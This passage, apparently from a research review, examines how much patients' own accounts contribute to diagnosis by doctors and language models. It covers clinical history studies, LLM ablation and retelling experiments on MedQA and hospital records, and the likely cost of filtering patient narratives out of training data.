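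| Wang and colleagues | 115 neuro-ophthalmology outpatients, United States | Right after history relayed by staff, with no letter | 88% |
| Leuppi and colleagues | 243 emergency patients, Switzerland | Right after referral letter and history | 41% |

Zander averages Platt's result with the first five in the table, giving each study the same weight, and gets 75.9%. Weighting by the number of patients lowers the average to about 66%, because Sandler's study is by far the largest. Neither average includes the Swiss emergency room study.

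In *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, Benseñor (2003) reports that the history accounted for 77.8% of diagnoses in her own unpublished Brazilian data. The choice of patients also affects this share. She excluded skin diseases, which doctors diagnose largely by looking, and conditions found by screening people without symptoms. She acknowledges that counting the screening diagnoses would lower the share.

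### Why the design favors history

History comes first in almost all these studies, so it is credited with every diagnosis that either it or a later step could have made. Suppose that history alone could identify the disease in 80% of patients, and that tests alone could independently do the same. Whichever comes first is credited with diagnosing 80% of patients, and the other with only 16%, which is 80% of the remaining 20%.

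Some researchers built this advantage into their criteria. In *Do emergency tests help in the management of acute medical admissions?* (1984), Sandler counted a test as helpful only if it led to a diagnosis or treatment change that the history and examination could not have produced. This is a sensible way to find wasteful tests, but it understates how much information the tests contain.

A diagnosis made after the history may match the final one and still be little more than a good guess. In Roshan and Rao's study, doctors rated their confidence in the correct diagnosis at 6.4 out of 10 after the history, 7.6 after the examination and 9.8 after the tests. In Peterson's study, the examination and tests helped mainly by ruling out alternatives and making the doctors more confident.

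The referral letter gave Hampton's doctors a further advantage. In 37 of the 80 patients, the final diagnosis was the same as the general practitioner's, and Cooke (2012), in *A is for aphorism*, suggests that the saying could just as well have been "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter". A referral letter can also include the general practitioner's examination findings, so some of the evidence credited to the history consisted of physical signs. Cooke adds that the illness had had longer to develop when the specialist saw the patient. But the letter can't fully explain the doctors' success, because the doctor in Wang's study did very well without one.

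How much doctors learn from the history depends heavily on the kind of patient. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their result beyond people referred with specific, fairly non-urgent complaints. In the Swiss emergency room, the trainees had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw an electrocardiogram, an X-ray or any blood results. From the letter and the history, they recognized 38 of 47 cases of asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease, but only 2 of 22 cases of coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. They recognized only 1 of 30 cases of chest wall pain, presumably because a doctor has to exclude the heart and lungs first. Listening to the lungs didn't help overall, so the low figure doesn't mean that examination did better than history.

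Doctors did much worse in a recent Dutch trial. In *The Impact of a Standardized Pre-visit Laboratory Testing Panel*, Vrijsen, ten Berg and colleagues (2021) followed 594 patients newly referred to a university hospital, many of them for fatigue, anemia or weight loss. Under usual care, the doctor's diagnosis on the first day matched the final one in 14% of patients. This rose to 24% when patients had a standard set of blood and urine tests before the visit. Doctors had access to the history in both groups, so the tests added something they had not learned by asking. But they still ordered further laboratory tests that day for 66% of patients in the testing group. A fixed panel can't cover everything, and the history helps a doctor choose what else to measure.

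Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, avoided assigning credit by the order in which information was gathered. They studied 442 patients admitted from an emergency department in Israel. According to HealthExec's *AIM*, a senior resident took the history, examined each patient, and read the basic test results and old records before making a diagnosis and naming what had helped most. Rutecki (2013), in *Is the history and physical examination worth performing anymore?*, reports that she credited the history alone for 19.8% of her correct diagnoses, and the history together with the examination, basic tests or both for another 71%. She credited the examination alone for 0.8% and the basic tests alone for 1.1%.

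In this study, the history was therefore sufficient for 20% of diagnoses and useful for 91%. The larger number is more relevant to an AI without access to patients' accounts, since it includes every diagnosis that might suffer. The study doesn't show how many of those diagnoses would be wrong without the history, because the resident always had it and doctors may misjudge what helped them.

There is also some evidence that the history gives doctors more than an earlier diagnosis. In eight of Hampton's patients, the doctor had almost no idea of the diagnosis after taking the history. The examination solved two cases, laboratory tests solved one, and the other five patients still had no definite physical explanation two months later. Eight patients are very few, but these results don't suggest that tests can easily make up for an uninformative history.

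### How much of the history a doctor needs

A history can be a single complaint or an hour of conversation, and the filters described earlier would treat these differently. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covers 119 primary care visits. The patient's main complaint was enough for the doctor to think of the correct diagnosis in 78% of the visits, and the rest of the history was enough in another 16%. Thinking of the correct diagnosis is easier than choosing it, because a doctor can consider several at once.

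In Wang's study, staff told a neuro-ophthalmologist each patient's age, sex, race and main complaint, and he had to name the single most likely diagnosis. He was right in 56% of cases. He then questioned the staff about the patient's history, still without seeing the patient, and was right in 88%. This experiment is the most similar of the group to giving a model a written case, since he could not use the patient's tone of voice or appearance. However, he had decades of experience and was one of the paper's authors.

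These two results suggest that even the medium filter would preserve much of the history's value, because it would keep plain complaints. Some of the best follow-up questions are also about the body. Wang and colleagues give the example of a headache caused by high pressure inside the skull, where the doctor needs to ask whether lying down makes the pain worse. But none of these teams separated sensations from beliefs, fears and behavior, so we can't tell from their percentages how much of the history's value each filter would remove.

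### Self-reports that predict death

Doctors eventually confirm many diagnoses with tests, so a patient's history might only provide the same information sooner. Researchers who study mortality can check this more directly by asking people to rate their own health, taking physical measurements of the same people, and tracking who dies.

In *Self-perceived quality of life predicts mortality risk better than a multi-biomarker panel*, Haring, Feng and colleagues (2011) followed 4,261 German adults for an average of 9.7 years, during which 456 died. People's answers about their health predicted death better than the biomarkers, and the two combined predicted it best. In *Self-rated physical health predicts mortality in aging persons beyond objective health risks*, Reinwarth, Wicke and colleagues (2023) also found that self-ratings improved the prediction in an older German population. According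 to *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality*, poor self-rated health was the strongest predictor of death among men in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the third strongest among women.

*Self-rated health in individuals with and without disease* cites evidence that self-ratings have less independent predictive power when more objective measurements are available. *The role of inflammation in the relationship of self-rated health with mortality* notes that after very broad adjustments, the higher death rate remains mainly among people with the worst self-ratings. This makes sense if people base their ratings on things a typical dataset omits, such as their symptoms, their medicines and what they can still do. A system with very complete records would then gain less from asking patients to rate their health.

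Self-rated health is a belief, so even the lenient filter would remove it from a text. Yet a system can use the rating as an indicator, as it can a report of chest pain. *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status* reports that poor self-ratings predict death more strongly in men than in women, and among poorer people than among richer people, so the system would have to account for these differences.

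Patients' reports can also help during treatment. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring During Routine Cancer Treatment* (2017), Basch, Deal and colleagues randomly assigned 766 patients with metastatic cancer to usual care or to reporting 12 common symptoms online. Nurses received an alert when a symptom was severe or getting worse. Median survival was 31.2 months in the reporting group and 26.0 months in the usual-care group. The trial took place at a single cancer center. A later trial by Basch's group at 52 community practices found better symptom control and physical function but no difference in survival. Software can send such alerts without understanding the patient, by comparing a score with a threshold, but the nurse who telephones afterward needs some understanding.

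### Patient reports as training labels

In all these examples, a doctor or a model receives the patient's report as evidence. A model can also learn to predict the report, which is then called the training label.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) used patients' reports this way in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same X-ray grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the grading scale misses painful damage in the knee.

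A model trained to reproduce doctors' grades would miss whatever the doctors miss. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out, and the researchers could extract it only because patients had said how much their knees hurt.

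Some of the 43% may have come from indirect clues in the X-rays, such as differences between hospitals or X-ray machines. In a later study, *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The predictions were better than chance. A knee X-ray doesn't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks must have used indirect clues, and a network that predicts pain could use similar ones.

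The knee network's training data contained no text about patients, so filtering out case reports would have changed nothing, but deleting the pain scores would have made the project impossible. Developers who remove "everything the patient said" therefore need to decide whether that includes scores in a structured record as well as text. Pain scores, like plain complaints, are of little use for manipulating people, so keeping them seems to add little safety risk.

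### From doctors to models

The diagnostic studies vary what a doctor knows about one patient while leaving the doctor's prior learning unchanged, so they resemble removing information from a model's questions much more than filtering its training data. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 76.6% of 30 vignettes from the history alone and 93.3% with all the information. These results look much like those for doctors, although exam questions that already include the decisive test results can give a different picture.

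The studies are relevant to medical AI because much of the useful information in an ordinary outpatient clinic comes from what patients say. A model trained without patient narratives would still have to interpret their words, or depend on a person to turn them into a list of findings.

*Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* (Herter, Wagner and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which patients failed to report 68% of their health problems. Written cases rarely include the doctor's questions, so even if a model's training data included every published case report, it would include only part of how doctors learn about such problems.

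The percentages don't show whether a model needs those reports to learn medicine, because they would be the same whether a doctor recognized angina from a textbook or from a hundred earlier patients. Comparing doctors with different amounts of experience might help, but experience is hard to isolate. At a German emergency department, Herter and colleagues compared supervised final-year medical students with physicians working alone. The ward team later changed the diagnosis for 10% of the students' patients and 22% of the physicians'. The students had fewer patients and fewer interruptions, and they discussed each case with a supervisor, which may well have made up for their inexperience. They had also spent more than twenty years among other people before they started, and a model's substitute for those years is the kind of text that a filter would remove.

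## Experiments that delete part of the case from the question

Most of the doctors in the diagnostic studies took the history first and then found out what the examination and tests added. In question ablations, researchers usually start with a complete case and delete one kind of information. Test results often matter more than what the patient said in these experiments, although 80% of diagnoses are said to come from the history. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the order in which researchers add or remove the evidence.

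### Deleting one kind of information at a time

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, tested eight models on MedQA and on Medbullets, a smaller set of harder exam-preparation questions. From the 1,273 MedQA test questions, they dropped 227 about basic science and kept 1,046 about diagnosis, treatment and prevention. GPT-4o then rewrote each question six times, each time leaving out one kind of information:

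- demographic data, such as age, sex and occupation
- history taking, meaning the main complaint and when the symptoms began
- past history, including earlier illnesses, family history and substance use
- physical examination findings
- laboratory and other test results
- other information, such as who came with the patient

On MedQA, the models lost the most accuracy without examination findings or test results. History taking and past history came next, and demographic and other information mattered least. On Medbullets, history taking mattered most, followed by demographic data, examination findings, test results and past history. Lim and colleagues describe this order in words but show the accuracies only in charts, without stating how many points the models lost for each category.

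They suggest that simple questions depend on a few findings and complicated ones on the whole case. That is plausible, but Medbullets has only about 300 questions, so its ranking is also less certain. The models are old too. The strongest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three of the eight had only 8 billion parameters. Newer models may be better at answering when part of the case is missing.

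These categories don't match the lenient, medium and strict filters described earlier. A complaint of dizziness and a fear of ending up in a wheelchair could both count as history taking, so the experiment can't show how much less damage a filter would do if it removed only the fear.

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) measured the losses in points. They used 469 diagnostic cases: 170 from MedQA, 129 from a similar collection called MediQ, and 170 from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where readers diagnose a patient from a picture and a short text. One model sorted each case's contents into six categories. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then had to name the diagnosis without seeing answer options.

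Deleting laboratory results lowered performance by 19.8 percentage points, imaging results by 16.6, symptoms by 7.2 and examination findings by 7.1. The paper's text gives no numbers for the remaining categories, past medical history and social history, but it lists the others from largest drop to smallest, so deleting either of these two presumably lowered performance by less than 7.1 points.

The figure for symptoms may be too low. In one sorted case that the paper prints in full, a 44-year-old man's "sudden chest pain" is listed under symptoms. The pain spreads to his left arm, gets worse when he breathes in and eases when he leans forward, but these details are under a separate heading, "History", which isn't one of the six categories. If the team kept that heading when it deleted the symptoms, the model could still read a good description of the pain.

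It is also unclear which cases the averages include. The losses for laboratory results, imaging and examination add up to 43.5 points, but when Wong and colleagues deleted all three at once, along with past and social history, accuracy fell by only about 29 points. They may have averaged each loss over only the cases that contained that kind of information. Only 100 of the 299 cases from outside MedQA include imaging, so the 16.6-point loss for imaging may apply only to cases that have it. Alternatively, some diagnoses may depend on several findings together, so that deleting either a scan or a blood test can cause the same wrong diagnosis.

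That larger deletion left the model with little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and its accuracy on the MedQA cases fell from 49.9% to 15.2%. The team then had it send up to ten questions to a simulated patient, a second model given the complete case. Accuracy recovered to 48.4% with the team's method for choosing questions and to 44.3% with a simpler method. The simulated patient's answers could also include test results, so this wasn't diagnosis from the history alone. But the recovery shows that most of the loss came from missing facts.

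### What the answer options give away

An ablation usually leaves the answer options in place, and these can reveal what the researchers deleted. In the thyroid case at the start, option C is "Thyroid hormone in the capsules". If the capsules are deleted from the vignette, they still appear in this option, and a model may infer that the exam writer had a reason to mention them.

Researchers can delete the whole vignette to find the baseline score a model gets from the answer options alone. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026) did this in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* with five models small enough to run on a laptop. On MedQA, the models averaged 64.3% with the question and 22.7% with only the options. The options-only score is close to chance, which is 25% for questions with four options and 20% for questions with five, like the paper's example.

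However, a question with one part deleted still reveals its topic. In another test, Alkiek and colleagues withheld the question but showed the models five textbook passages that a search program had used the question to select. Accuracy rose to 39.8%, although the models saw no description of the patient. For these models, about 40% is therefore a more realistic floor than 23% when only part of the question is deleted.

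The floor for large models is probably higher. In tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the best model reconstructed 30% of the hidden MedQA questions from their options. They didn't ask the models to pick an answer without the question, so the study doesn't measure that floor. It does suggest that memorization is less of a problem than the reconstruction rate implies. Two AI raters checked 120 successful reconstructions and judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and ordinary medical knowledge. They found no details that could only have come from memory. When asked to continue a question from its first half and the name of its dataset, models came close to the original wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts.

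Models score much lower when the answer options are removed and the vignette is kept. The fall from 82.3% to 50.9% mentioned earlier combines three sets of questions. On MedQA alone, average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.3%, with GPT-5.6 Luna falling from 94.7% to 76.5% and MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, from 92.0% to 56.1%. Average accuracy fell further without the options than Llama's did without the laboratory results, although the models and cases differ. A multiple-choice ablation can easily understate how much a model needs the deleted text, because the options partly make up for its absence.

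### Hospital records, with fields added and deleted

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,306 real hospital records of patients with rare diseases, which are less tidy than exam questions, whose writers choose what to include. Its model, RareSeek-R1, had further training on medical text, including records from the same hospitals. When given the complete record, RareSeek-R1 gave the right diagnosis as its first choice in 68.4% of cases.

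The team started with the chief complaint and added one field at a time, in the order doctors usually collect them. They also started with the complete record and deleted each field separately.

| Field, in the order added | Change when added (points) | Loss when deleted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 47.5 (accuracy with this field alone) | 22.1 |
| History of the present illness | +8.6 | 13.2 |
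| Family history | −4.1 | 11.7 |
| Physical examination | +2.3 | 10.5 |
| Specialist examination | −2.0 | 10.6 |
| Tests | +16.1 | 16.1 |

The chief complaint was the most valuable field in both directions, ahead of the tests. This differs from the result for Llama and is closer to the findings about doctors. But 47.5% is surprisingly high for a rare disease and a single field. Patients in a large hospital have often seen other doctors, and their chief complaint may mention an earlier finding or even a suspected diagnosis. In that case, some of the useful information came from tests done elsewhere, as some of it came from the referral letter in the British outpatient study.

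Family history shows how much the order can matter. Adding it third lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, but deleting it from the complete record lowered accuracy by 11.7. A family history of seizures, for instance, may mislead a model that otherwise has only the patient's complaint, but help once the model also has a brain scan.

Some of the drop may also have come from deleting text at all, whatever the text said. Every deletion lowered the score by at least 10 points, even though adding the two examinations had hardly changed it. If RareSeek-R1 trained mostly on complete records, it may do badly on any record with a missing section. Deleting random text of the same length would be a useful comparison, but neither Wong's team nor Lim's reports one.

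### Diagnosis from the history alone

An experiment that follows the doctors' order gives the model only the history. The ChatGPT study mentioned earlier, *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, did this with GPT-4. The model diagnosed 23 of 30 cases correctly from the history alone and 28 from the full case. The vignettes came from a set that *The BMJ* published in 2015 for testing online symptom checkers. The researchers asked for the single most likely diagnosis and used a new chat each time.

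With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 30 runs from 59% to 88%, so the similarity to the doctors' figure could be partly luck. The cases were also simple, and 21 of them were infections.

Some of the failures reflect gaps in the vignettes more than GPT-4's ability. The history in the meningitis case contained only headache and fever, and the history in a case of middle ear infection didn't mention the ear. A doctor would have asked about a stiff neck or an earache, but GPT-4 had to answer from the text it was given.

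The choice of cases made the history look slightly less important. The team started with 45 vignettes and excluded 12 that contained only a history, with no examination or tests, and three that had no single diagnosis. If GPT-4 had diagnosed all 12 correctly, its scores would have been 35 of 42 (83%) from the history alone and 40 of 42 (95%) from the full case. The gap would have shrunk from 17 points to 12.

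Small models can also do fairly well without test results. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of their datasets, DDXPlus, describes patients by symptoms and history. On 500 of its cases, the models had to choose among 2 to 20 candidate diagnoses and were right 55% to 74% of the time.

None of these results shows how the same models would have done with only the examination and tests. We therefore know what the history contributes when it comes first, but not how much performance would drop without it.

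### How the order determines the credit

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 25% of questions correctly with no case at all, 70% with only the history, 65% with only the tests, and 90% with both. Adding the history first raises accuracy from 25% to 70%, a gain of 45 points. Deleting it from the complete case lowers accuracy from 90% to 65%, a loss of 25 points. Both figures are valid measures of the history's contribution, and their average is 35 points.

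The same calculation for the tests gives 40 points if they come first, 20 if they come last, and 30 on average. The two averages add up to 65, the difference between no case and a complete one. Economists call this average the Shapley value. With more than two kinds of information, it is the average over every possible order.

Exam writers tend to include decisive test results. Suppose they do so here, and the test results alone are now enough to answer 80% of the questions, while the other three accuracies stay the same.

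| Points credited | Tests alone give 65% | Tests alone give 80% |
|---|---|---|
| History, added first | 45 | 45 |
| Tests, added after the history | 20 | 20 |
| History, deleted from the complete case | 25 | 10 |
| Tests, deleted from the complete case | 20 | 20 |
| History, average | 35 | 27.5 |
| Tests, average | 30 | 37.5 |

With the numbers in the right-hand column, two researchers studying the same model and the same questions would reach opposite conclusions. One who followed the doctors' order would conclude that the history contributes more than twice as much as the tests, while one who ran an ablation would conclude that the tests contribute twice as much as the history.

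The order in which information is given probably explains most of the apparent difference between doctors and models. Most of the studies of doctors gave them the history first, whereas models get the blood test from the start, so deleting the history hurts their performance only when the test can't replace it. When GPT-4 received the information in the same order as the doctors, its result resembled theirs.

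Exam questions include test results that a doctor would have ordered only because of a complaint, such as the cortisol level in the steroid case. An ablation that removes the complaint leaves these results in place, so it understates what a real system would lose by ignoring patients' complaints.

The gap between 45 and 25 points in the first example measures how much the history and the tests overlap. Statisticians calculate it as an interaction:

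accuracy with both − history only − tests only + neither = 90 − 70 − 65 + 25 = −20

The number is negative when the two kinds of evidence partly replace each other, and positive when they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone, as with the prednisone and the low cortisol in the earlier vignette.

Liao and colleagues measured such interactions between individual findings. They used the model's preference for a diagnosis rather than its accuracy, and calculated that preference as the log probability of the diagnosis's option letter minus that of the strongest rival. For DDXPlus, they selected eight findings per case and tested all 256 combinations. They then ranked the effects of single findings, pairs and groups of three. Single findings accounted for 18.0% of the combined strength of the top effects, and single findings and pairs together accounted for 45.6%.

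This means that the effects of single deletions are a poor guide to what happens when several things are deleted at once, as they would be by a filter that removed everything the patient said. Deleting one finding at a time does not necessarily miss 82% of what matters, though, because the total also counts overlap and evidence for rival diagnoses. None of the ablations above deletes all the symptoms and all the history while keeping the examination and tests. If past history often makes up for missing symptoms, the loss from deleting both could be much larger than 7 points.

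Liao and colleagues also checked whether deletion itself distorts the results. Some effects made no medical sense, such as a stronger preference for an asthma attack because the patient had *not* traveled recently. Some models responded quite differently when the team replaced findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them. The number of suspicious effects per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 in BioMistral, a small medical model, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 in Qwen 2.5.

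Deleting a detail can help. When Liao and colleagues removed irrelevant skin findings from a case of inguinal hernia, the model favored the right diagnosis more strongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better on Medbullets treatment questions without the "other" information. An average loss therefore includes both cases where the model needed the narrative and some where the narrative distracted it.

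### The missing psychiatric cases

Deleting the patient's account should do the most damage in psychiatry, but most of these experiments include little or no psychiatry. Wong and colleagues' cases cover eight specialties, none of them psychiatry. None of the 30 vignettes given to GPT-4 had a mental illness as its diagnosis. The hospital records describe rare diseases, so they contain little about common disorders such as depression. Lim and colleagues didn't exclude psychiatric questions, but they report their results by task rather than by specialty.

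The Image Challenge probably adds to the bias because its cases need something to photograph or scan. This excludes most patients with migraine, irritable bowel syndrome or depression.

Even a small share of psychiatric cases can change the average considerably. Suppose that deleting the symptoms lowers the score by 7 points in ordinary cases and 60 points in psychiatric ones. Behavioral health makes up 5% to 10% of Step 2 CK. With psychiatric cases at 5%, the average loss would be about 10 points, and at 10% it would be about 12. The 60 is a guess, but blood tests can't be much of a substitute for what a depressed patient says.

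In the history-only experiment, GPT-4 might have diagnosed fewer than 77% of the excluded psychiatric patients. According to the GPT-4 study, these patients often have long and complicated histories, which clinicians describe in vague or inconsistent terms. Leaving them out therefore makes models look less dependent on patients' accounts and perhaps also better at using those accounts.

The only experiment with a psychiatric diagnosis is a small study by Nazzal, in which GPT-4.1 nano had to distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from memory trouble caused by depression. A third of the vignettes omitted something a doctor would want to know, such as a relative's account, the course over time, a memory test or an assessment of mood. The model still chose correctly in 34 of the 36 incomplete trials that had a right answer, and it indicated every time that it needed more information. But it had only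 two diagnoses to choose from, and the vignettes kept plenty of other clues, so the result doesn't show that a model could recognize depression without the patient's account.

### Why the loss would differ if the text were missing from training

The invented model described earlier scores 90% on complete cases and 65% without the history. To predict that a model trained without patient narratives would also score 65% on complete cases, we would have to assume that it would get nothing from the history it is given and would understand test results as well as the original model does.

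The history in the question would probably still help the filtered model, because a textbook can explain many of the facts in it. But the model might interpret test results less well, because its training data would lack the case reports that connect them to diagnoses. Patients' words might also be so unfamiliar that they distract the model, as the skin findings did in the hernia case, and it could then do worse with the history than without it.

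Researchers could separate these effects by giving both models both versions of each question. The original model scores 90% on complete cases and 65% without the history. Suppose the filtered model scored 75% and 60%. Of the 15 points it lost on complete cases, five would come from interpreting the test results less well, because it also scored five points lower without the history. The other ten would come from making less use of the history, which would add 15 points to its score instead of 25. An ordinary ablation measures only the original model, and its results are compatible with almost any scores for the filtered one.

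## Experiments that keep the facts and change how they are told

Deleting the patient's account removes both the facts in it and the way the patient told them. Developers who would rather rewrite case reports than delete them are assuming that only the facts matter. Researchers can test this assumption by giving a model the same case told in several ways and comparing its scores.

### The same case in three voices

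*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) uses 1,000 MedQA questions about diagnosis, treatment or the choice of test that include some history from the patient. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retold each case three times. The clinical version is in the third person, as a doctor would write it. The other two are in the patient's voice. In the "socioeconomic" version the patient talks mostly about money and work, and in the "cultural" version the patient talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. An automatic checker rejected retellings that had lost any of the original facts. Three physicians then read 300 retellings and flagged no missing or altered facts.

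Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% accuracy on questions in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. The pooled drop for the two patient voices was 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), and all twelve models did worse on both. Larger models were more accurate, but their drops were no smaller. The team tested no leading commercial models. The best models now score far above 63.5% on MedQA, so their drop may be smaller.

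One question describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who over eight months has become irritable and rude, lost track of his money and begun to forget the names of things. The correct answer is Pick's disease, or frontotemporal dementia. In the clinical version he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read a metaphor as a symptom.

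That is probably only part of the explanation. In the socioeconomic version, the man says plainly that he isn't seeing things, and the text ends with the complete original question, including its statement that he has no hallucinations. Eight of the 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia. The clinical version also makes the question easier. The original question describes him as rude to customers and having trouble with his finances, while the clinical version uses the textbook terms for frontotemporal dementia, "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction". Some of the 9.6 points may therefore come from the easier clinical wording.

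### Length, age and added details

The retellings differed in length and content as well as voice. The clinical versions averaged 117 words, the socioeconomic ones 261 and the cultural ones 301. Only about half of the patient versions gave the age as a number, and most added something that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. To check whether these differences explained the penalty, Singh and colleagues measured it on subsets of the questions.

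| Questions compared | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Shorter half of the retellings | 9.4 |
| Longer half of the retellings | 9.8 |
| At most one relevant addition in each patient version (344) | 9.4 |
| Age given as a number in both patient versions (299) | 8.5 |
| Both of these conditions (106) | 6.5 |
| Original question attached to the socioeconomic version (84) | 6.8 |

Length and added details made almost no difference, and the missing ages account for about a point. In the 84 cases in the last row, the models had every sentence of the original question and still did worse than with the clinical version. Adding a patient's story to a complete case seems to distract these models, much as irrelevant skin findings did in the hernia case.

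The team doesn't claim that voice alone is responsible, because it generated the patient versions at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's writing more random. The voices are also somewhat artificial. The shopkeeper in the cultural version says that the names of things hide from him "like shy birds in a thicket", and the physicians rated the cultural retellings the least realistic of the three. The experiment shows that small models are sensitive to these retellings, but not how much accuracy they would lose with real patients.

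### Rewriting the account, or filling in a form

Singh and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty. They told the models to reason step by step, to ignore the patient's way of speaking, or both. They also had models convert the patient's account into either a clinical vignette or a fixed schema, then answer without seeing the original. The schema had fields such as age, sex, main complaint, symptoms present and absent, examination, test results and medicines. The averages below leave out one medical model that couldn't follow the conversion instructions.

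| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both instructions | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in the schema, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
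| Answer from the account and the schema together | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |

Rewriting the account halved the penalty and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points. The schema reduced the penalty just as much, but only by lowering accuracy on every voice, most of all the clinical one. A model that guessed at random would have no penalty. Across the three voices, accuracy was 7.1 points lower with the schema than with the rewrite, and it was lower in all 11 models.

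The fall from 64.5% to 56.4% on the clinical voice is the most useful result here for anyone planning to turn case reports into structured findings. Those versions had no metaphors or money worries for the schema to remove, so the models gained nothing to offset the information lost in conversion. An AI judge compared a sample of the conversions with their source texts and estimated how many of the facts each conversion had kept.

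| Voice | Facts kept by the schema | Facts kept by the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 80% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic | 73% | 84% |
| Cultural | 72% | 81% |

The schema mostly lost context, such as exposures, negative findings and the type of scan. It had no field for exposures or for remedies the patient had taken, and its instructions excluded home remedies. The diet capsules in the thyroid case could easily have been lost this way. A better schema would lose less, so the 7.1-point loss doesn't measure the effect of structure in general. But a schema's designer has to predict which kinds of facts will matter, which isn't necessary when the facts are written in sentences.

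Rewriting also adds facts the patient didn't give, because models fill gaps with what a vignette usually contains. In 34% of the rewritten patient accounts, the model gave a numeric age that the patient hadn't stated, typically about eight years off. A vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the account appeared in 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites, 19% of the cultural ones and 8% of the clinical ones. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, so the models were sometimes recalling it from training. In the audited sample, each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

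Part of the rewrite's advantage came from the setup. Models that answered from a rewrite also received the exam's wording of the final question, while those that answered directly often had only the patient's version. Rewriting reduced the penalty by 3.3 points on the 207 cases where both patient versions included the exam's wording, and by 5.6 points on the rest. The penalty that remained after rewriting seems to come from lost facts, since it disappeared in the audited sample once the team accounted for how many facts each rewrite kept.

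The rewriting instructions are also a fair test of something like the lenient filter on exam questions. The model had to drop emotions, cultural framing, metaphor, finances and family pressure, and keep symptoms, medicines and remedies. Scores fell by 1.2 points on the clinical voice, which had little of the dropped material, and rose on the patient voices. These models could evidently pick an answer without the patient's worries, but exam questions don't cover whether the patient will take the treatment.

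But the model that dropped the worries had to interpret them first, using what it had learned about how people talk to turn "phantoms or spirits" into "no hallucinations". A model trained without patients' words might be unable to do this.

### When a list is as good as a story

*LatentDx* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) changed only the form of each case, whereas the schema also lost facts. Its rare-disease cases came as lists of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for symptoms and signs. GPT-5.5 turned each list into a clinical narrative without being given the disease, so the narrative was based only on the terms. Three small models then diagnosed 401 test cases, using similar earlier cases from one simulated hospital.

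| Model | Lists of terms | Narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 44% |
| MediPhi | 49% | 46% |

One model did better with prose and two did slightly worse. With 401 cases, differences this small could be due to chance, and there is no sign that the models' performance depended on having a story.

Results are very different with hospital records, because the text comes first and software has to extract the terms from it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested their model RaDaR on records from three Chinese hospitals. With the full text, the right diagnosis was among its five suggestions in 66.9%, 72.6% and 84.1% of cases. With only the extracted terms, the figures fell to 35.1%, 28.6% and 55.6%. Yang and colleagues found an even larger drop for RareSeek-R1, whose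 first choice was right in 68.4% of cases with the full record and 19.2% with the terms.

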